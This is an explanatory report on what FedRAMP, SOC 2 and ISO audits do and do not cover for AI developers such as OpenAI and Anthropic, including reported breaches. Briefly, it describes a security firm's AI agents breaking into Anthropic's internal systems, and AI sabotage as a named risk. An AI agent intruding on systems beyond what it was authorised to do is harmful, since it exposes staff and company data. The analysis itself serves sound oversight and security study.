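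Staffing is a more direct concern for 20x because FedRAMP now does work that sponsors used to do. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, after cuts by the Trump administration. People who had worked for FedRAMP called it little more than a rubber stamp. The opinion piece *Navigating FedRAMP 20x and the continuous compliance imperative* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) blamed the cuts for delays to the 20x guidance.

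FedRAMP authorised more than 100 services in the six months to July 2025. If 24 people each worked 900 hours in that period and only reviewed services, they could spend an average of at most 216 hours on each one, less than half the time spent on GCC High without a result. This rough estimate suggests that FedRAMP, which hopes to certify thousands of services, would struggle with more than a few difficult cases at once. It doesn't prove that the reviews were shallow, because most services are far simpler than GCC High and automated evidence may save time.

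GSA says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memorandum on FedRAMP, rejects this narrower role. The memorandum called for an expert programme able to test providers' claims, and Mill says the public expects more than a "paper-pusher" when something goes wrong. GSA's approach could work if agencies studied the files closely, but ProPublica reports that they often lack the staff to do so.

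## How much of the assurance comes from cloud providers?

A frontier developer that rents computers from a cloud provider relies on that provider's guards, locks, hardware and basic software. The developer's auditors usually don't examine these. For a SOC 2 report they typically assume that the provider's controls work, and for FedRAMP they can credit the developer with controls already assessed at the provider. The federal authorisation for Anthropic's Claude for Government belongs to another company, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

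### Who secures what

Cloud companies divide security work under a model they call "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, hardware and base services such as storage and networking. The developer secures what it builds on them, and the customer secures its own use of the product.

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that runs in a rented data centre. The cloud provider is responsible for stopping thieves from taking disks out of the data centre, the developer for preventing bugs that show one hospital's conversations to another, and the hospital for closing the accounts of nurses who leave.

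A company can be both a provider and a customer in this arrangement. Palantir's *Shared security responsibility model* makes Palantir responsible for security "of the cloud" and its customers for security "in the cloud". Palantir in turn relies on infrastructure providers for things like physical security.

The division of responsibility also depends on the product. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP implementation guide*, Google provides the required monitoring for its own Gemini models and for Anthropic's models. If a customer picks an open-source model, Google still gets the serving infrastructure authorised, but the customer is responsible for the model's security. Customers also have to choose the settings needed for FedRAMP High, because Google doesn't enforce them by default, so an agency can use an authorised service in a way that breaks the rules.

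### Inherited controls

An inherited control is one that a service gets credit for because its underlying platform operates it. In FedRAMP's security-plan template for the traditional route, the service's provider states where each control comes from, and one of the boxes it can tick is "Inherited from pre-existing FedRAMP Authorization". A developer could tick that box for the lock on a data-centre door and name its cloud provider's authorisation, without having to describe the lock.

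Many controls are split between the two companies. In an example from Second Front, which sells a hosting platform similar to Palantir's, system monitoring is shared: the platform monitors network traffic and infrastructure logs, while the software company collects records of logins and transactions in its own application. The platform's owner sets out who does what in a customer responsibility matrix. The assessor checks the software company's part but doesn't re-test the data centre.

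These matrices would show how much a developer can inherit, but Google Cloud shares its own only under a non-disclosure agreement. A High authorisation requires 410 controls, and outsiders therefore can't count how many of them a developer on Google Cloud operates itself.

### How a SOC 2 report treats a supplier

In a SOC 2 report, a subservice organisation is a supplier whose controls the audited company depends on. The company can deal with it in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls, the supplier's managers sign their own assertion, and the accountant tests both companies' controls. Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier's service and the kinds of controls the company expects it to have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls.

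The inclusive method requires the supplier's cooperation. A cloud provider with thousands of customers could hardly host an audit by each customer's accountant, so companies normally carve out their cloud provider. METR did this with AWS, so it could not list any physical access controls of its own.

Complementary subservice organisation controls are the controls that a company assumes its supplier has. The company may also assume that its customers have certain controls, called complementary user entity controls, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. If either set is missing, the company may break its security commitments even though its own controls work.

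OpenAI's SOC 3 report from 2023 carved out Microsoft Azure, which hosted OpenAI's API. The accountant didn't examine Azure's controls, so the accountant's opinion holds only if those controls worked. This was a normal way to write the report, and OpenAI didn't hide it, but a reader who saw only a badge wouldn't know about the condition.

A careful customer could ask Microsoft for its own SOC 2 report on Azure and compare it with OpenAI's. The two reports should cover overlapping periods, and Microsoft's should cover the Azure services that OpenAI used and show no serious exceptions in the controls that OpenAI relied on. The conclusions in Microsoft's report would depend on customers like OpenAI having their own controls, such as restrictions on who could log in to their Azure accounts. OpenAI's accountant could test those restrictions and check that OpenAI had read Microsoft's report. Neither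 company's accountant would necessarily test how the two sets of controls worked together.

### Claude for Government, layer by layer

AI companies that wanted to sell to the US government in 2025 could seek their own FedRAMP authorisation or work through a provider that already had one, according to FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership*. Anthropic was interested in getting its own authorisation but worked through an authorised provider in the meantime.

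As of November 2026, Anthropic states that neither its own API nor Claude Enterprise has a FedRAMP authorisation. It is seeking a Moderate authorisation for Claude Enterprise but has no confirmed date for it. It describes Claude for Government as its "FedRAMP-High authorized product", but tells readers to look for it in the FedRAMP Marketplace under Palantir's name. The entry, *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, is for the part of Palantir's cloud called Supporting Services.

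Claude for Government uses FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's authorised environment. In the programme's AWS Marketplace listing, Palantir advertises that companies will avoid an "onerous and expensive accreditation process" by inheriting that environment's controls, and that they can get an agency's authority to operate in months or even weeks instead of years.

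Suppose a benefits officer asks Claude to summarise a claim. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes what happens next. The Claude Desktop program on the officer's computer reads the file and sends a request to the Claude for Government service. The service passes the request to a model inside the FedRAMP High boundary and logs the request but not its contents. The answer goes back to the officer's computer, where the program stores the conversation.

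If Claude searches the web, the query leaves the boundary and goes to a search company. Claude first rewrites the query to remove identifying details, and by default the officer has to see and approve the exact text. Anthropic says this is the only case in which traffic leaves the boundary. The claim file was never stored inside the boundary, so the agency still has to protect the officer's computer.

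Anthropic is responsible for the program and the service. In July 2026 it added Claude Code, its coding assistant, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), the change required a formal notification under FedRAMP's rules. Customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement can read the notification and a summary of a penetration test. The announcement doesn't name the tester, but it states that sensitive operations on Anthropic's side need approval from two people, a control an assessor could test.

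Palantir supplies the authorised environment. In a press release, it describes its FedRAMP High authorisation as covering all its products and programmes, including FedStart. The FedRAMP Marketplace dates that authorisation to 19 November 2024, five months before the companies announced that Claude would join FedStart, so the assessment behind it almost certainly didn't include Claude for Government. Later yearly assessments may have included it, but it isn't clear who carried them out or how closely the assessors examined Anthropic's part.

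Today's data centre suppliers are harder to identify. In April 2025 Palantir announced that Google Cloud would host the Claude application and that the model could run on Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart* (Palmer, 2025) named Anthropic as the first software company to use the arrangement.

The product has changed since then. The plan was to offer Claude for Enterprise at FedRAMP High and at Impact Level 5, a Defense Department level for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic now offers a desktop program with no web version, and marks Impact Level 5 as "not included". In its current descriptions of the product, Anthropic doesn't name a cloud provider beneath Palantir. Google Cloud may well still supply the buildings, hardware and base services, but the latest public confirmation found is from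 April 2025.

Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* names Coalfire Systems as its assessor. Coalfire was also one of the two firms that assessed Microsoft's GCC High. If Claude for Government still runs on Google Cloud, an agency that uses it relies partly on an assessor that Google hired, for work that began years before Claude existed.

| Layer | What it supplies | FedRAMP status | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
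| Agency | Computers, files, user accounts | Makes its own decision to use the service | The agency's own security staff or contractors |
| Anthropic | Desktop program and government service | Under Palantir's authorisation | Not clear |
| Palantir | The authorised environment | High, since 19 November 2024 | Not clear |
| Google Cloud (2025 plan) | Data centres, hardware, base services | High, since 4 December 2019 | Coalfire Systems |

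### What does the approval of a model check?

Agencies can also get Claude through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for sensitive government work. Amazon holds the authorisation for this route. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data* reported in June 2025 that AWS had gained approval to offer Anthropic's and Meta's models at the High level.

AWS has to add each model separately. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) named two approved models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and said newer ones might follow. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High approval for those three model families on 25 June 2026.

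In its list of authorised services, AWS states that the certification of Bedrock's serverless models, which AWS runs for its customers, covers "secure transmission, execution environment, access controls, encryption, and monitoring capabilities". These all concern the service around the model, so the certification does not mean that an assessor has examined each model's behaviour.

A model's approval also depends on where AWS hosts it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* has one column for models approved at FedRAMP Moderate in its ordinary US regions and another for those approved at FedRAMP High in GovCloud. The higher approval level in GovCloud doesn't mean the model itself is safer there.

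Google Cloud says more explicitly that individual language models "aren't independently authorized under FedRAMP". Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud’s Vertex AI* (2025), however, announced that "Claude models are now authorized" for High workloads on Google's platform. A reader could easily take that to mean that the government had approved Claude itself. Anthropic now calls its models components of a service, which is more accurate.

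AWS doesn't explain why models are approved one by one, but a new model may need new software to run it. The OpenAI and Nvidia models approved in June use Mantle, a newer Bedrock system for running models, so there was more to assess than the models' weights.

AWS also states that neither its own staff nor the model's developer can see prompts, answers or weights while a model is running in GovCloud. If so, the secrecy of an agency's prompts there depends mainly on Amazon, but the agency still depends on the developer to deliver the right model. If an intruder had altered the weights before OpenAI handed them over, AWS would encrypt and monitor the altered model in the same way.

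### What inheritance gains and what it misses

AWS advertises the practice as "Compliance inherited, not rebuilt", and there is a good case for it. If fifty software companies rent space in the same data centre, having fifty assessors inspect its physical security adds little, and they can spend their time on what each company has built. A large cloud provider can also afford guards, specialists and custom hardware that a small developer couldn't, and many customers have a reason to read its audit reports. FedRAMP's *Google Services (Google Cloud Platform Products and underlying Infrastructure)* records 29 authorisations of Google's platform. A developer that ran its own server room to avoid inheriting anything would probably be less secure.

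The weak points are where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins. Second Front warns that a vague responsibility matrix leaves some controls that each company thought the other was responsible for. Second Front wants to sell a platform with clear matrices, but its business depends on customers inheriting controls, so it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of inheritance.

Claude for Government has a boundary of this kind between Anthropic and the agency. Administrators can list the outside addresses that some of Claude's tools may contact. Anthropic's documentation clearly explains that this list doesn't apply to connectors, which link Claude to other services such as Microsoft 365 and call them directly from the user's computer. An administrator who hasn't read this might leave the list empty and think that Claude can't send anything out. Administrators can block a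 connector's tools or require approval for each use, but someone at the agency has to read the documentation and choose those settings, and an assessor of Palantir's environment wouldn't do this for them.

The inherited layer can also have gaps. Since 2020, FedRAMP has required services at the High level to keep the most sensitive data in the United States or territories under US jurisdiction. Google Cloud acknowledges that some of its services have an asterisk in the Marketplace because they don't meet this requirement, and that its assessor hasn't yet reviewed new evidence for some of them. It suggests that customers encrypt the data with keys they control. There is no public sign that Claude for Government uses any of these services, but a company that inherits from Google needs to check which services it uses.

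Inheritance also makes it easy to give the developer credit for another company's work. Claude for Government is listed at High and OpenAI's government products at Moderate, but Anthropic's product is in Palantir's environment, whereas OpenAI took its own service through FedRAMP. Agencies can also get OpenAI's models at High through Amazon. The levels determine which data an agency may put into each service, but they are a poor way to compare the two developers' security.

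Even a single company can hold authorisations at two levels for the same product. Gemini for Government is authorised at High as part of Google Cloud's larger boundary. According to Google Cloud, it also received a separate Low authorisation under 20x in January 2026, with FedRAMP as the assessor. The lower level reflects a less demanding process and doesn't mean the product became less secure.

### Data centres built for one developer

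All of this assumes that someone has audited the underlying infrastructure, which is less certain when a developer trains its models in a data centre built for it alone. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the ISO example, moves its training to a new site.

If AWS ran the site as part of its ordinary cloud, AWS could extend its existing audits to cover the site, though it could be in use for months before an assessor visited. AWS puts "generally available services" in scope and has new features tested at the next opportunity, and a cluster designed for one customer might not count as generally available.

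If a property company owned the building and Alder owned the computers, Alder could inherit much less. The landlord might supply fences, guards and electricity, while Alder looked after the machines and the network. The landlord's part would still need an audit before an accountant could reasonably rely on it. The contract would also have to settle details such as who checks the repair crew and who watches them while they work near the servers.

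If Alder owned and ran everything, it would have no supplier's controls to inherit. Unlike METR, which leaves physical access to a supplier, it would need its own controls and evidence that they worked. This would affect its SOC 2 report only if the site was inside the system boundary.

A private site can be safer in some ways. No stranger can rent the server next to Alder's and try to break out of it, and Alder can insist on stricter searches at the door than a cloud customer can. But a private site has no other customers to demand an audit report or complain about its exceptions. Alder's most valuable unreleased models could be in a building that no outside auditor has visited, while its chatbot runs in a cloud with a FedRAMP High authorisation.

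## What do breaches at certified developers show?

Outsiders have obtained internal information from OpenAI and Anthropic while those companies held security credentials or were about to receive them. In the best-documented cases, the outsiders mostly reached staff conversations, business records or a supplier's computers, which auditors examine less closely than the services sold to customers. No public evidence shows that an auditor approved a control that wasn't working, but this can't be ruled out because most of the audit reports are confidential.

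### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. The *New York Times* revealed this in July 2024, citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

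OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to a fuller version of the article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The two sources said the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, since they thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right, but they did not tell the FBI, which could have checked independently.

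Some OpenAI employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing future AI from causing serious harm. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. A spokesperson said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". The spokesperson added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by the news site The Information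 that OpenAI had accused him of leaking to journalists. The public record doesn't establish why OpenAI fired him, and knowing the reason wouldn't show whether his memo was right about security.

### The breach and the audit

OpenAI's SOC 3 report, the public one that left out Microsoft Azure's controls, was in preparation at about the same time.

| Date | Breach | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | The audited period ends |
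| Early 2023 | A hacker reads the staff forum | |
| April 2023 | Executives tell employees | The accountant signs the opinion |
| July 2024 | The *New York Times* reports the breach | |

The hacker therefore got in after the period the accountant examined. The accountant's opinion could be correct about the last months of 2022 even if a control failed a few weeks later. Any weakness the hacker used may already have existed in December, but how the hacker got in is not public.

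The forum was also probably outside the system boundary, because the report covered the service OpenAI sold to customers, and a forum where employees discuss research need not be connected to it. But the forum and the API may have shared a login system, which the accountant would have had good reason to examine.

It is unclear whether a later report covered early 2023. Companies usually try to avoid gaps between reports, so there may well be a confidential one that starts in January 2023, but OpenAI's trust portal currently lists periods going back only to January 2025.

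### When does a SOC 2 report have to mention a breach?

AICPA's rules for SOC 2 reports require a company to describe some security incidents, but not all. Under description criterion DC4, as reproduced by Unified Compliance, the company must describe an incident if it resulted from controls that were "not suitably designed or operating effectively", or if it otherwise led to a significant failure to meet the company's service commitments or system requirements. The company should explain what happened, when, the extent of the damage and how it dealt with the incident.

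In a Type 2 report, DC4 applies only to incidents during the audited period, and the rest of the description is limited to the same period. According to a summary of SOC reports published by the U.S. Department of Labor (2022), managers describe the system as it was "throughout the specified period". An incident in February 2023 would not belong in the description for a period that ended in December 2022.

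AICPA's attestation standards require the accountant to ask managers whether they know of any events between the end of the audited period and the signing of the report that could significantly affect it. Suppose the period ends in December and, before the accountant signs, the company discovers in February that an intruder had been reading customers' files since November. The accountant would have to reconsider the conclusion about November and December, because the discovery concerns the audited period. If the intruder first got in during February, the conclusion could stand, but the report might still have to mention the intrusion to avoid misleading readers. METR's statement that it had no significant incidents between August and December 2025 covers this kind of gap between the end of the period and the signature.

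On the known facts, these rules probably didn't require OpenAI to mention the breach in the report it received in April 2023. The breach happened after the period the report covered, the forum was probably outside the boundary, and the hacker took no customer information. The *New York Times* doesn't give the day of the staff meeting, so it isn't clear whether the accountant signed before or after it. But executives must have known about the breach before they announced it, and the accountant should have asked them about recent events, though their answer is unknown.

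The result could have been different if the hacker had got past a control that also protected the API, such as a shared login system. An accountant who learned that this system had failed in February would have wanted to know whether it had worked in December. A confidential report covering early 2023 would also have had to describe the breach if one of the controls it covered had failed.

Even then, the public might not have found out, because DC4 applies to the confidential SOC 2 report and not to the public SOC 3 report. The SOC 3 report evidently didn't mention the breach, since Morris writes that OpenAI had not reported it publicly before July 2024.

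The executives' reason for staying silent closely resembles part of the SOC 2 test. They considered whether the hacker had taken customers' or partners' information, and the test in DC4 is whether the company broke its commitments to customers. Theft of a company's own research counts for little under either. This is sensible for a report to customers, because a customer who uploads medical records mainly needs to know about those records. It is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a rival state could steal AI designs.

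### Did the audit fail?

A critic could draw three different conclusions from the 2023 case, and each needs its own evidence.

The most serious possibility is that the audit failed, meaning that the accountant approved a control that was badly designed or wasn't working during the audited period. Showing this would require knowing how the hacker got in, whether the same weakness existed by December 2022 and whether the accountant should have found it, none of which is public.

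More likely, the breach fell outside what the audit covered. The accountant examined a service during one period, and the hacker entered a staff forum after that period had ended. OpenAI was still responsible for protecting the forum, but a more careful audit of the same service over the same months might not have helped.

The remaining possibility is that readers thought the report covered more than it did. Someone who saw a security badge in 2023 might reasonably have assumed that OpenAI's research secrets were safe. There is no good evidence of how many people made this mistake, but the misunderstandings that FedRAMP found among federal employees show that it can easily happen. A customer who relied on the report only for the safety of API data would have had no reason to feel misled after this breach.

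Aschenbrenner's criticism could be correct even if the audit was sound. He worried about foreign governments, which can spend years on an operation and recruit people inside a company, while the accountant judged whether OpenAI's controls gave reasonable assurance that it would keep its promises to customers.

### Three later incidents

More recent incidents raise the same questions about scope. The last column relies partly on inference, since the system descriptions are confidential.

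| Incident | Information at risk | Credentials | Was the affected system in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Account details of OpenAI's API users | SOC 2 Type 2 for the API | The API was; Mixpanel's own computers almost certainly weren't |
| Recording device at OpenAI, September 2026 | Conversations in an executive meeting room | ISO 27001; SOC 2 Type 2 up to 30 June 2026 | The room probably wasn't; the building's door controls may have been |
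| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Business records and staff messages | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 for commercial products; ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably not, though some shared IT systems may have been |

#### Mixpanel

Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with software for analysing how people used the API's website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers broke into some of Mixpanel's systems with an SMS phishing message, a text that tricks the recipient into giving access. The hackers exported data including names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers.

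OpenAI stressed in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that "this was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" and that the hackers had not obtained passwords, payment details or the contents of chats. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days after OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware of the attack. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, then stopped using Mixpanel and began extra security reviews of its other suppliers. In December it corrected the announcement, which had mentioned only API users, to say that the data also covered some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the API's website.

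The Mixpanel incident comes closest to what a SOC 2 report covers. OpenAI's report for July 2025 to June 2026 includes the date of the incident, and it covers the API and the privacy category. OpenAI's accountant wouldn't normally test Mixpanel's computers, but would examine how OpenAI managed its suppliers, because the security criteria require a company to assess and manage the risks from suppliers. If OpenAI promised to review Mixpanel's security every year, the accountant could check that it did. But even if OpenAI did every review on time, the reviews might not have stopped someone at Mixpanel from being deceived by a text message.

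DC4 required the report to mention the incident only if one of OpenAI's own controls was at fault or the exposure counted as a significant failure to keep its promises. OpenAI's decision to demand more from suppliers suggests that it saw room for improvement, but doesn't prove that a control had failed. A hospital administrator with access to the report can check whether it describes the incident and, if it doesn't, ask OpenAI why it concluded that DC4 didn't apply.

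#### Cathedral

Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting body. In October 2026 it reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours by exploiting flaws in business software made by other companies. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of the messages were about advanced AI models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

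Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, where they could see business contact details and basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The two companies disagree about what else the incident means.

Cathedral called the breach a wake-up call for every company in America, because flaws in ordinary office software had been enough to get into such an advanced organisation. It said it had kept its access to data to the minimum. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report security flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los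 sistemas internos* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked Cathedral's access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Washington Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网's summary of his comments, he said Cathedral had found a significant problem that is hard for any company to solve, but Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

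Sales and personnel records are not part of the service customers buy, so they were probably out of scope for Anthropic's SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificate. It is less clear whether the IT systems were in scope, because a system that manages employees' accounts could also control access to the product. The controls the accountant tested could also have included a company-wide rule for approving new software. The scope of Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is too unclear to tell whether it included any of these systems.

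Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' tools. If so, the systems most likely to be covered by the certificates withstood the attack better than the others. This fits the idea that auditors and security staff concentrate on the product, but it is one attempt by one team, and nobody has shown that certification made the difference.

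#### The recording device

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer had put it there two days earlier, although he was not authorized to enter the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the room had no camera at the time. OpenAI then installed one, which allegedly filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The company informed the FBI and fired him.

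The meetings in that room often covered confidential research and business plans, according to the complaint as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer at the time said the allegations seemed wholly out of character. 凤凰网 reported that the engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

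OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the period up to 30 June, so the accountant's tests couldn't have picked up an event in September. OpenAI promises in its security terms to use badge and PIN or biometric checks at its facilities, and an accountant may well have tested those. But these checks are meant to keep strangers out, and an employee can pass them legitimately. A background check at hiring might not help either, because it can't reveal what the employee will do a year later.

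If OpenAI's next SOC 2 report follows the last one without a gap, it will cover September 2026. It would have to describe the incident if a control in the report had failed or if OpenAI had broken a significant commitment to customers. If customer data was safe, as the company says, the report could properly leave the incident out unless it listed a control that had failed, such as one on access to executive meeting rooms.

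The alleged recording, the 2023 breach and part of what Cathedral took all involve employees' conversations about their work. Someone can learn about a new training method from such conversations without access to the computers that run it. An audit centred on a product protects these conversations only where the company's general controls happen to cover them.

### Why a few incidents can't give a breach rate

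Four incidents at two companies show that a credential doesn't make a breach impossible, but they don't show whether certified developers suffer more or fewer breaches than others. A breach at a certified developer could still be likely even if certification halved the risk. For example, if certification cut a developer's chance of a serious breach from 20% to 10% a year, and six certified developers faced that risk independently for three years, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one breach among them (1 − 0.9^18).

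There is also no good comparison group. Mistral and xAI have no known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but both report SOC 2 audits. The developers without any known credential are too few, and disclose too little, for their apparent breach record to be informative. Large developers are more attractive targets and more likely to buy audits, so certified companies could suffer more attacks for reasons unrelated to certification. Studies of many ordinary companies can account for some of these problems, but four incidents are too few to do so.

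The incidents above are also only some of those reported. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had exposed details of its Mythos model in a publicly accessible database, and that outsiders later gained unauthorised access to the model. Yildirim mentions another 2026 case, in which ethical hackers found flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts.

The number of incidents that never became public is unknown. The 2023 breach stayed secret for more than a year until unnamed sources revealed it, and the Cathedral case became public because a security company wanted to publish its findings. A developer with good monitoring and a bug bounty programme may appear to have more breaches than one that doesn't look for them.

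## Do the audits cover catastrophic risks?

The three audits cover part of managing catastrophic risks, mainly security and record-keeping. None requires a company to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to hold back a model that could. The ISO/IEC 42001 audit comes closest because it requires a company to consider how its AI could harm society, but the company decides how much harm to accept.

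### What managing catastrophic risk involves

Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both revised in 2025, set capability levels at which the developer has to add safeguards. Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers many of the same topics and also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities.

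Together, these documents call for eight kinds of work. Unless otherwise noted, the details below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

- Identify the threats. Anthropic names four: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams make new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and AI that automates research.
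- Test models for dangerous capabilities.
- Set thresholds that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress.
- Build safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- Protect the model's weights from theft and tampering.
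- Oversee the company's own use of its models. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from people or from other AI systems.
- Respond to incidents. The EU code's reporting duty belongs here.
- Give someone the authority to halt. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development and release can go ahead.

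In the table, "required" means a company can't pass without doing the work in some form. "Indirect" means the auditor examines something that helps with it, and "absent" means nothing in the criteria deals with it. The marks are based on the published criteria, but a company that does more could have an auditor check the extra work too. The FedRAMP column uses control codes from the traditional route.

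| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify threats | Required: 6.1.2 risk assessment, 6.1.4 impact assessment | Indirect: CC3.2, risks to the company's objectives | Indirect: RA-3, risks to the service and its data |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Indirect: A.6.2.4, tests of the company's choice | Absent | Absent |
| Set thresholds | Indirect: 6.1.1, the company's own risk criteria | Absent | Absent (levels rate the data, not the model) |
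| Build safeguards against misuse | Indirect: 6.1.3 risk treatment | Absent | Absent |
| Protect weights | Indirect: 6.1.3, if the company identifies theft as a risk | Indirect: CC6.1 and CC6.3, inside the boundary | Indirect: AC-6 minimum access and SI-7 integrity checks, inside the boundary |
| Oversee internal use | Indirect: A.6.2.8 event logs, A.9.2 responsible use | Indirect: CC6.3 access, CC7.2 monitoring | Indirect: AC-6 minimum access, AU-6 log review |
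| Respond to incidents | Indirect: A.8.4 telling users, 10.2 corrective action | Required: CC7.3 to CC7.5, for security incidents | Required: IR-4 handling and IR-6 reporting, for security incidents |
| Give authority to halt | Indirect: A.6.2.5, conditions for deployment | Indirect: CC8.1, approval of changes | Indirect: CM-3, approval of changes |

Only three of the 24 marks are "required", and two of those concern ordinary security incidents. SOC 2 and FedRAMP are marked "absent" for capability tests, thresholds and safeguards against misuse, which are the parts of a safety framework that deal with what a model can do. AICPA's draft criteria of October 2026 mention prompt manipulation, which might change one of these marks to "indirect".

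### A state-backed group steals the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The figures are RAND's rough estimates of the largest operation at each level.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
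| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

A SOC 2 accountant starts from the company's promises to customers, and an ISO 27001 auditor starts from the company's own assessment of its risks. A FedRAMP level reflects the harm a failure could do, not the strength of the attacker the service could withstand, so FedRAMP High doesn't correspond to SL4. Because these ordinary security audits don't start from an attacker, their certificates can't be converted into RAND levels. The controls METR lists in its SOC 2 report, such as background checks, quarterly access reviews and fast patching, help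 against all these attackers, but on their own they would probably not stop the last two.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer who works on the training cluster at Alder, the invented developer from the ISO example. The engineer passed a background check four years ago, and each quarter a manager correctly confirms that the engineer still needs access. The engineer logs in with a hardware key and copies the model's weights for the service in small pieces over two months, so that each transfer looks like routine work. An accountant who tested all of Alder's controls would find no exceptions despite the theft, because every control operated as Alder described it.

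RAND's advice for preventing this kind of theft includes keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them and running a programme to detect insider threats. Alder could list these measures among its controls, and an accountant would then test them. The accountant can confirm strong protection where a company has chosen it, but the criteria don't require it, and they don't apply if the cluster is outside the boundary.

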